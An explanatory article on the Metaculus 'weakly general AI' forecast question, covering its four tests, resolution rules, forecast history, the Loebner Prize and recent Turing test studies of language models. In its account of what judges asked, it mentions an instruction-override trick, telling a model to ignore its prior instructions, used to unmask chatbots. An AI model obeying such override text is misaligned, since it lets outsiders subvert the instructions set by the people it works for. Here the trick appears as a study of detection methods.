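# The Metaculus "weakly general AI" question: its four tests and how AI systems met them

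## What the question asks and how it can be settled

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI", opened on 18 January 2020, is a public forecast of when someone will announce an AI system with a modest but broad set of human abilities. To qualify, a single system must pass for a person in a text conversation, use common sense to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college-admissions exam), and explore every room of Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game.

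Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to precisely worded questions and receive scores when the answers are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide it, and resolving a question means settling it officially. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret the wording differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

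On a "when" question, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent ones, and usually reports it as a median date. A median of 7 February 2027 means the forecasters collectively think the event is as likely to happen before that day as after it.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) lists its author only as "Anthony", who is almost certainly Aguirre. In an interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said that whether an event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes a decision, and that most of the value of such questions comes from defining the event exactly. He made a partial exception for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board), where he thought a Metaculus date of 2030 instead of 2035 does change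 what people in AI safety think about.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question with its original reasoning. In expert surveys, estimates of when general AI would arrive varied widely. In one survey, half the researchers gave even odds of it arriving by 2040, while a fifth put the even-odds date at 2100 or later. Aguirre wanted to narrow that range, so he needed an event that people could recognise when it happened. The question's original title referred to the first "Artificial General Intelligence" system. The present title's "weakly general" better describes the four tests, which Aguirre meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

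### The four tests

The first test is a Turing test, which the system must pass "reliably" and which must be "of the type that would win" the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind, now defunct. Aguirre attached no number to "reliably", so it could mean fooling most judges once, or doing so repeatedly with new judges. "Of the type that would win" means that a system doesn't have to win the actual prize, but it leaves open how long the conversations last, how skilled the judges are and how many of them the machine has to fool. A five-minute chat with members of the public and a long interrogation by experts are both Turing tests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, meaning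 that a judge can look for whatever the machine is worst at, whereas the other three set a fixed task.

The second test uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences containing an ambiguous reference that common sense resolves in opposite ways. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small," "it" means the suitcase. The system has to score at least 90% on "a robust version" of the challenge, which presumably means one where a program can't get the answers from accidental patterns in the wording. Aguirre's example is WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems, but a comparable data set will do if people score 90% or more on it. The criterion has no rule about preparation, so it seems to allow both fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model further on thousands of similar sentences,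 and few-shot testing, in which the model sees only a handful of worked examples in its prompt. The two methods can produce quite different scores.

The SAT criterion has the clearest threshold. On the full mathematics section of a standard SAT from about 2015 to 2020, the system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. It must do this "using just images of the exam pages", so a person can't type out the questions or describe a graph in words for it. This was a serious obstacle in January 2020 because the language models of the time (neural networks trained to predict text) couldn't take images as input. The original wording also required that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but that limit has since been deleted.

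In the last test, the system must "learn" the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls", and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Aguirre's text links to an earlier Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. Some of the conditions are easy to apply. A program that reads the player's position from the game's memory isn't relying on visual inputs, and a high score doesn't count as exploring the rooms. An Atari console draws about 60 frames a second, so the 100-hour limit is about 21.6 million frames, however fast the simulation runs.

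The word "learn" is hard to apply to present-day general-purpose models. In 2020 the obvious candidate was a program that started with no knowledge of the game and improved by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The 100-hour limit is clear for such a program, because all of its experience comes from playing. A present-day model may have been trained on walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge before it first plays the game. If it then plays well within a few hours, it is far below the limit, but one can argue about whether it learned the game or already knew it. The criterion doesn't exclude such prior training, though nothing in its wording shows that Aguirre had that case in mind.

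### One unified system

A single system must meet all four criteria. Aguirre required "a single unified software system", which rules out putting a chatbot, programs for Winograd schemas and SAT problems, and a game-playing agent behind a common menu and calling them one system. For example, the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or to report its progress aloud and identify objects while playing a video game.

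The explanations are evidence about how the system is built, and he added that he didn't really mean them as a further test of introspection. If the part that plays the game can't communicate with the part that talks, the system can't describe the ladder it is climbing, and that failure shows that separate systems have been joined together. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be a faithful account of the computation behind the answer, which is much harder to establish.

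The requirement works well against the bundle of specialists it was written to exclude. It is less clear how it applies to modern systems, in which a general model usually plays a game through a harness, which is software that sends it screenshots, carries out its chosen actions and keeps its notes. A harness that only delivers images and button presses seems equivalent to eyes and hands. One that also maps the rooms or plots a route between them does some of the playing itself, and at some point the system playing the game is no longer the one that took the SAT. Similarly, a company might tune one copy of a model for natural conversation and another for games, and sell both under a single name. On a strict reading, these are two systems. Aguirre's own gloss, "a single system applicable to many problems", helps somewhat but doesn't specify how much surrounding software is too much.

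### Who decides, and which date counts

There are two ways to satisfy the question. Someone can directly demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system is able to. The second route is surprisingly easy because it requires no public test, only that the developers vouch for the system and that people have good reason to believe them. But they would still have to vouch for all four abilities, and an AI company has little commercial reason to test its newest model on an Atari game from the 1980s.

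If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, a panel of three rules by majority vote. Its members are the question's author, Aguirre, and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith. He did not name the experts in advance or specify how much disagreement triggers a vote.

Metaculus would probably not accept this arrangement in a new question. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to leave resolution authority to the site's administrators and not to give it to themselves or other members. The guidelines also ask for criteria that leave little room for discretion, and recommend checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened, a test they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The SAT threshold passes this test, but "reliably" and "of the type that would win" do not, because the clairvoyant would need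 to know what Aguirre meant by them.

For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group identified in the question's criteria with authority to decide the outcome. Aguirre's panel resembles a looser version of this. Only administrators can formally resolve a question, so the panel would probably make the ruling and an administrator would record it.

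An administrator can also end a question without an answer in two ways. "Ambiguous" is for cases where nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict. "Annulled", an option since April 2023, is for cases where the question is unclear even though the facts are known, or where events have overturned one of its assumptions. Forecasters get no score in either case. Annulment is more relevant here, since the most likely problem is that people agree about what a system did but disagree about what the question required. Administrators can clarify an open question, but they try not to change its meaning much, because people have already made forecasts on the old wording. This question has nearly seven years of forecasts, which is a strong reason to leave even its vague wording alone.

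The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the qualifying system and its capabilities. If a company publishes full results in March and the panel decides in December that the system met the criteria, the question resolves to March. The date is less clear if the company announces the model in March and an outsider first gets it through all 24 rooms in September. The rule's phrase "and its capabilities" seems to favour September, but someone could argue for March if the announcement described the model's abilities broadly enough.

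### The forecast since 2020

The community's median prediction fell from around 2050 to the mid-2020s in little more than three years, and later changes were smaller. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the median was a little over two years away and wondered whether this was the "fire alarm" for AGI. That July, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020.

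| Date of reading | Source | Median | 25th to 75th percentile | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Leong | about mid-2025 | not given | not given |
| July 2023 | The Decoder | January 2026 | not given | not given |
| March 2025 | Metaculus | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | 1,591 |
| June 2025 | Metaculus | 7 February 2027 | 20 November 2025 to 4 December 2029 | 1,645 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 | 1,663 |
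| Early September 2025 | Metaculus | 16 April 2027 | 10 January 2026 to 19 May 2030 | 1,675 |
| Late October 2025 | Metaculus | 17 October 2027 | not given | about 1,700 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | about 1,700 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | Metaculus | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |

Between March 2023 and June 2026, the median forecast date became about three years later, so the event stayed roughly two years away. Forecasters are predicting when whoever resolves the question will judge that a system has met its written criteria, so the shift doesn't mean they decided AI had stalled. A forecaster can be very impressed by the models and still doubt that anyone will put one through the right version of all four tests.

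The percentiles also show how much of the forecast was on existing systems. Because a ruling can use the date of an earlier announcement, a forecaster who thinks that an existing system already qualifies, and that the panel will agree, should put probability on past dates. Every 25th percentile in the table from June 2025 to June 2026 was later than the day of its reading, so less than a quarter of the combined forecast was on systems that developers had already described.

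By the latest reading, the median had moved more than nine months earlier, to 3 September 2027. The forecast for Metaculus's companion question on "general AI", which has more demanding criteria, also moved earlier, from February 2033 (as of June 2026) to 8 November 2030. Another question, on the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, depends directly on the weakly general AI question; its median was 28.1 months. Metaculus still listed the weakly general AI question as unresolved at that reading, and it is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200.

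## The Loebner Silver Prize and the end of the contest

The weakly general AI question takes its standard for a Turing test from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the prize. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he recalled that he had once planned to write an AI program himself, but realised that even if it could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it. The English mathematician Alan Turing had proposed the test in 1950, and philosophers and AI researchers had argued about it since, but as far as Loebner knew, nobody had formally held one.

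Every year, the program that the judges found most human won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if it fooled none of them. Loebner also offered two larger one-time prizes, which no program ever won. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a silver medal and $25,000 would go to a program that fooled half the judges in a typed conversation, and a gold medal and $100,000 to one that also sounded and looked like a person.

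The gold requirement was Loebner's own idea. In *Re: Turing Test question* (2001), an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, he said he believed Turing had meant the test to be broader than people recognised. He had also wanted to include robotics, but the prize committee disagreed. The whole committee later resigned, and when Loebner then announced the requirement for sound and vision, people in online AI forums protested so fiercely that he didn't have the strength to try for robotics. The weakly general AI question requires only the silver standard, which a system can meet by text alone.

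### The first contest, in 1991

The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who refereed in the room where the human participants sat, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organising committee, chaired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knew that no program of the time could pass an open-ended Turing test, so it made the test easier by giving each program and each human a single topic, which the judges had to keep to. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and deliberately chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

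The plan was for six programs and four humans, but faulty equipment reduced the humans to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked all eight participants from least to most human, then drew a line separating those they took for machines from those they took for people. On average, both humans ranked above all six programs, but five of the ten judges put the best program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans, was there to discuss Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about the subject.

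Five out of ten judges is half, the share that the silver medal required, but the committee didn't accept that Weintraub's program had passed a Turing test. When Weintraub advertised it as the first program to do so, Dennett demanded that he stop or face a lawsuit. The program mostly repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns switched and reacted to keywords, as the chatbot ELIZA had done in 1965. Weintraub cleverly chose "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so that a judge could mistake a nonsensical reply for whimsy. Shieber thought Weintraub thoroughly deserved to win.

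After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the contest's ban on trickery, so a judge who followed the rules could hardly unmask the program.

The scoring had a smaller flaw, because the judges knew that at least two participants were human. Once only two humans remained, a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to label a program as human to reach two. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the event, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

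### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

Shieber thought the contest was premature. He argued that a technology prize works when it has a clear purpose and its task is just beyond what people can already do. His model was the Kremer prize, which the British industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. The basic science already existed, several teams competed, and the *Gossamer Condor* won in 1977.

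He then imagined a similar prize awarded every year in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil (the cross-section that gives a wing its lift), so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces that human flight has made little progress. The announcement was a dig at Epstein, who had concluded from the 1991 contest that there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA.

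Shieber thought changing the rules wouldn't help. Existing programs would have a chance only if the organisers restricted the conversation, and then simple tricks would win. Turing's argument that a machine must be intelligent to pass for human also depends on the judge being free to raise any subject, whereas the 1991 contest limited judges to set topics such as dry martinis. Shieber suggested that Loebner's money would do more good as a prize for original discoveries, with a committee choosing the winners.

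Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test itself, and that Shieber's article on the lessons of the contest proved that it was working. He thought a guaranteed annual prize would give entrants time for long-term work, because there would always be another contest to enter. He also defended the springs, arguing that earlier attempts to fly with them might at least have made coaches more comfortable for passengers like Mozart, who complained about what the mail coach did to his backside after travelling to Vienna in 1781.

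Shieber was largely right about how progress would come. As late as 2018, entrants were giving answers that look like reactions to keywords. The programs that eventually did well in Turing tests were language models, which came out of general research on predicting text. In the experiment behind UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But Loebner has a reasonable claim about the test. His contest gave people decades of practice in running one, and the organisers fixed the worst problem by letting judges talk about anything and use whatever tricks they liked from 1995. In a letter to the magazine Salon, Loebner (2003) called the old restriction a "horrible rule" and asked his critics how the contest now differed from what Turing had described.

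### The 2018 finals

The length of the conversations also kept changing. In 2003, judges had five minutes with each participant. From 2004 to 2007 they had at least 20 minutes for each pair of a program and a human, in 2008 and 2009 they had five minutes for both at once, and from 2010 they had 25. The closest any program came to silver under the open rules may have been in 2008, one of the years with short conversations, when Elbot fooled three of its twelve judges. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* reports that Elbot told a judge it had poured milk over its breakfast instead of oil, and that the breakfast had rusted. Its developer, Fred Roberts, said that it tried to dominate the conversation so that the judge wouldn't bring up subjects it couldn't handle.

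The 2018 contest, at Bletchley Park in England, was the last in the traditional format. The organiser was AISB, a British society for AI research that had run the prize since 2014. Programs first had to get through a selection round of 20 fixed questions with no follow-ups. The finals then worked as follows:

1. Four judges, four programs and four humans took part.
2. In each of four rounds, every judge questioned one program and one human by text message for 25 minutes, without knowing which was which.
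3. The judge then had to decide which of the two was human.
4. By the end, each program had faced all four judges, for a total of 100 minutes of questioning.
5. A program that fooled half the judges would win silver.

Sources disagree about how many of the four judges a program had to convince to win silver. The usual figure is half, or at least half according to IOL, but a judge from the 2014 contest wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that it was three. A program truly indistinguishable from a person would have an 11 in 16 chance of winning silver if it needed two judges, and a 5 in 16 chance if it needed three.

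Mitsuku, a chatbot by the British developer Steve Worswick, won the bronze medal in 2018. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains the answers that Mitsuku and ten other programs gave in the selection round. Each answer earned up to two points, and Mitsuku scored 25 out of 40, two points behind a program called Tutor.

Some of Mitsuku's answers were good. Asked where one should look for love, it replied "On the internet." But when asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, it replied "Earth is the third planet." Even a person who didn't know that the answer is 60 degrees would know that the question wasn't about planets. The word "third" had probably triggered a stock answer.

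The last two questions of the round resembled Winograd schemas. One said that if a chicken roosts with a fox they may be eaten, and asked what may be eaten. Mitsuku replied, "Is this a riddle? Is it part of a car?" The other said that someone had to go to the toilet during a film because it was too long, and asked what was too long. Mitsuku asked whether it had been worth going to, then recited a dictionary definition of "long". Of the eleven programs, only Momo answered both correctly (the chicken and the film), and it came eighth overall.

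In the finals, a judge who got an answer like the one about planets could ask another question about triangles. The forum post *Steve Worswick wins Loebner Prize 2017!* reported that no program had fooled any judge in the previous year's finals, which Mitsuku also won. A program had to fool two judges to win the Silver Prize.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, suggested that a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 would probably look human on the 20 selection questions, but that the finals would be much harder. In the author's experience, an unpractised judge could usually tell a chatbot from a person after two minutes, and the Loebner finalists faced 100 minutes with experts.

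Judges can also recognise a modern chatbot because its answers are too knowledgeable. Worswick had observed that a program that gives the exact population of Norway is less convincing than one that can't. The LessWrong author thought that fine-tuning, or perhaps just better instructions, could fix this, but that a chatbot without either would fail. At the time, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024, which the author found hard to imagine. The question was still unresolved after that date, which supports the author's doubt about the timing but doesn't show that every system available by then would have failed to convince Loebner judges.

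### The last contest

In 2019, AISB moved the prize to Swansea University in Wales and made it part of a four-day public festival called "AISB X: Creativity Meets Economy". AISB (2019) advertised a "new and extended" chatbot show alongside an art exhibition. Seventeen chatbots took part instead of four finalists. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, talked to them and voted, knowing that all of them were machines. A jury also voted for its favourites. Mitsuku won for a record fifth time.

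AISB still called this the world's longest-running Turing test competition, but it was no longer a Turing test. The programs were judged on how much people liked them. There were no hidden humans, so nobody had to decide who was a machine, and no program could have fooled half the judges in the sense the silver medal required.

In its account of the event, AISB reported more than 300 visitors, and more than 200 children from six local schools at its chatbot workshops. It judged that the exhibition had succeeded in getting people to discuss the technology, and as outreach the event seems to have gone well. But the account doesn't explain why AISB gave up the hidden humans, or describe the contest as the last one. There was no contest in 2020 or afterwards. Mitsuku's answers from the year before suggest that chatbots had not become too good for the contest.

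### What happened to the forecasts

The end of the contest was a problem for forecasters, because several Metaculus questions used the silver medal as a milestone. The clearest example is Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), question 8025. It opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. On 27 October, Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous". "Annulled" would have fit better, but Metaculus didn't have that option yet.

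Far more people had forecast on question 73, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* It closed with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 40% and 75%. It was still unresolved in December 2024. In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters estimated a gap of 1.3 years between the silver test and AGI. That question also depends on somebody deciding that a system has passed the silver test, since the gap can't be measured until then.

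The weakly general AI question could still be resolved after the contest ended because it includes the words "of the type". Only the contest's organisers could award a silver medal, but anyone can recruit judges and hold a test of the same type. However, somebody has to decide which tests count as that type.

### What counts as a test "of the type"

Metaculus administrators have given a partial answer. They read the criterion as requiring an adversarial test with judges who are reasonably well informed about the subject. They based this on past Loebner transcripts, in which the chatbots faced Winograd schema questions, which an ordinary person making conversation wouldn't think to ask.

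This interpretation adds to the original criteria in Our World in Data, which do not mention the judges. It seems a sensible reading of what Aguirre wanted, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The Winograd-type questions in the 2018 transcripts come from the selection round, where every program got the same 20 questions and nobody was trying to expose it as a machine through conversation. They show that the organisers knew about Winograd schemas, but they don't show whether the judges in the finals did.

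The judges' backgrounds varied. In 2013, all four were professors, among them the AI researchers Roger Schank and Noel Sharkey. The 2014 panel included two computer scientists and the television presenter James May. In 2015, the judges were two journalists, a film director and a writer. The better argument for the administrators' reading comes from 1991, when a program built on ELIZA's methods fooled half of the judges, who had no expertise and were under orders not to use tricks. The criterion would have little value if a test like that counted.

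Another Metaculus question is less vague because its conditions are in the title. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had 175 forecasters and a median of 10 May 2029, which is later than any median for the weakly general AI question since March 2023. A system can't be weakly general in Aguirre's sense until it has passed his Turing test, so if the two Turing tests were equally hard, the weakly general AI question should have the later date. Forecasters may expect the panel to accept something easier than a long, informed and adversarial test. The gap is only weak evidence of this, because the two groups of forecasters are different and one is about ten times the size of the other.

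The administrators' reading doesn't specify who has to run the test, how long it must last or how many trials it needs. The contest's history doesn't settle these points either, because its rules varied. A company could cite the 2008 finals to justify giving twelve judges five minutes each, while a critic could cite the 2018 contest to insist on 25 minutes.

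## Language models in Turing tests

The Loebner Prize ended before language models were good enough to win it, so the evidence on how they would have done comes from later experiments. The best known are by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported the first experiments in which a machine passed a three-party Turing test, where a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a third experiment with longer conversations.

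Jones and Bergen's earlier tests had only two parties: a judge talked to one partner and said whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges called the best version of GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% and 67% in a controlled test. A trusting judge can call every partner human in this format, but in a three-party test the judge has to choose between the machine and a real person.

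### The five-minute experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the three-party test first with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses before they had the results.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness competing with the machine. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and wrote the first message in each. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed wouldn't reveal which witness was the machine. After at most five minutes, the judge picked one witness as the human and explained why. Judges never learned whether they had been right. The median conversation had eight messages, and because the two sides took turns, a typical judge asked each witness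 only about four questions.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. In some games, Jones and Bergen gave the three language models a minimal prompt with instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. The prompt also included background that a participant would have, such as recent news and the current psychology courses. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa got a persona prompt, which added instructions to behave like a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture well and liked using slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models.

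The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. If judges were guessing, it would be 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
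| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether judges were paying attention. Inattentive judges would have picked it as the human about 50% of the time, but they picked it far less often. In both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more than 50% of the time, so they weren't guessing there either, but responding to something that led them to choose the wrong witness.

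The result for LLaMa is weaker. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve in a small experiment. LLaMa's 45% with the undergraduates comes from 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 55%. By the same rule, both models passed without the persona among the Prolific workers, at 42% and 47%, on about 70 games each. GPT-4.5's result with the persona doesn't have this problem because it is well above 50%.

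The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 wasn't significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it had been told that it was in a Turing test and what its goal was. Bergen said in UC San Diego's account of the study that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how. The human witnesses got no persona instructions, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

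### What the judges asked

Most judges made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had expected.

The most successful judges hit random keys, used nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for making a language model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Joseph Weintraub had already recommended gibberish for unmasking his own program in 1991. Few judges tried any of these methods, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether the tricks themselves worked or whether better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love,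 were among the least useful, since the models' training data contain plenty of writing about such experiences.

When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Judges were right most often when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. One judge picked a witness for not knowing something "that any AI should know". Many of those who picked ELIZA did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

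Jones and Bergen also put a version of the test online for anyone to try. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter described identifying the human with two questions. The first was "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight and stuck to that answer when the commenter asked if it was sure. The human correctly answered nine and sounded annoyed at the follow-up. The commenter didn't know which model was on the other end, so this isn't evidence about GPT-4.5 in particular. It does show how a judge can use knowledge of where language models tend to fail, and the Metaculus administrators want roughly that kind of judge.

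### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short for a Turing test, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games that judges couldn't end early. They recruited 205 more Prolific workers, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

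Jones and Bergen conclude that the models also pass with the longer limit, and by their criterion they do. But among Prolific workers alone, LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's score looks unchanged only because the earlier 56% averaged the Prolific workers with the stricter undergraduates. Either drop could be chance, but two drops of about the same size suggest that the extra ten minutes helped judges somewhat. In the five-minute experiments, judges also did better against LLaMa in longer games. Within the 15-minute experiment, however, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. It would be rash to extend any of this to 25 minutes, the length of a round in the 2018 Loebner finals.

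### Other tests

The largest set of tests comes from the laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. Only some of the tests involved conversation; others used image captions or eye movements.

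In the main conversation test, judges read finished exchanges and said who was human. They recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, only a little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues then held a live version, in which a judge questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time. They could now choose the topics and follow up on anything suspicious, and GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question, saying it was an AI program. The people typed on phones, so their replies also differed from the machine's in length and timing.

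GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the 100% accuracy is not a reliable guide to current ones. It is more useful to compare reading with questioning, since the same laboratory got near-chance results from reading and perfect accuracy from questioning. This is a reason to discount tests without live questioning when the standard is an adversarial contest. One such test is *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), in which people and GPT models judged written answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) addresses a different question, reusing 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test how well language models do as judges.

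Two other unusual live tests made the judge's task harder or easier. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) mixes several AIs and several people in one test. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tested whether a machine can pass for a specific person. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages, and 20 of that author's friends and colleagues judged it for up to ten minutes each. Judges picked the machine over the real author in 7 of 20 rounds. When the machine and a friend both pretended to be the author, judges picked the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

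These judges knew their target very well, but the rules made the impersonator harder to detect. Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In the human-only version, which offered $10 a round, players could lose the prize for asking a personal question off the topic. The 1991 Loebner contest had similar restrictions, which its organisers later dropped.

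Older language models did badly in other three-party tests too. Jones and Bergen cite earlier tests in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o, which had no persona prompt, also did badly in Jones and Bergen's own test, so such results are a poor guide to how well newer models with a good prompt would do.

### Comparison with the 2018 Loebner finals

None of these tests matches the Loebner finals, but Jones and Bergen's come closest because their judges questioned a person and a machine side by side on any topic they chose.

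| | Loebner finals, 2018 | Jones and Bergen, five minutes | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for each pair of witnesses | 25 minutes | up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Judges | a panel of four | 284 students and online workers | 205 online workers |
| Judges' knowledge | depended on the year's panel | laypeople | laypeople |
| Incentives | medals and money for developers | course credit or pay, no bonus for being right | pay, no bonus for being right |
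| Verdicts on each machine | 4 | 123 to 254 | 95 to 151 |

The Loebner finals were stricter in most respects, though four verdicts are too few to measure anything well. It isn't clear how much the judges' knowledge matters. In Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no better than others at spotting the models, though such people did better in their 2023 test. Zhang and colleagues gave their reading tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machines more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising people. Nobody has yet reported how experts do in a long live conversation with a recent model that has a good persona prompt.

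Incentives could matter as much. A worker who earns the same for a right or wrong answer has little reason to think up a tricky question, and small talk is the natural way to fill five minutes. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges with something at stake might be better at telling humans from machines.

### Fooling two judges out of four

Under the usual account of the silver medal, a program in the 2018 finals had to fool at least two of four judges. Suppose that each judge independently picks the program as the human with probability *p*. The chance that no judge does is (1 − *p*)⁴, and the chance that exactly one does is 4*p*(1 − *p*)³. The program wins silver in all other cases:

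P(silver) = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³

For a perfect imitation, *p* is 1/2, so the chance is 1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 11/16, or about 69%. The last column below uses the stricter rule of three judges.

| Chance per judge | Example | At least 2 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | ELIZA, five minutes | 23% | 4% |
| 30% | a fairly poor imitation | 35% | 8% |
| 36% | GPT-4.5 without persona, five minutes | 45% | 14% |
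| 50% | a perfect imitation | 69% | 31% |
| 59% | GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 81% | 46% |
| 73% | GPT-4.5 with persona, five minutes | 94% | 70% |

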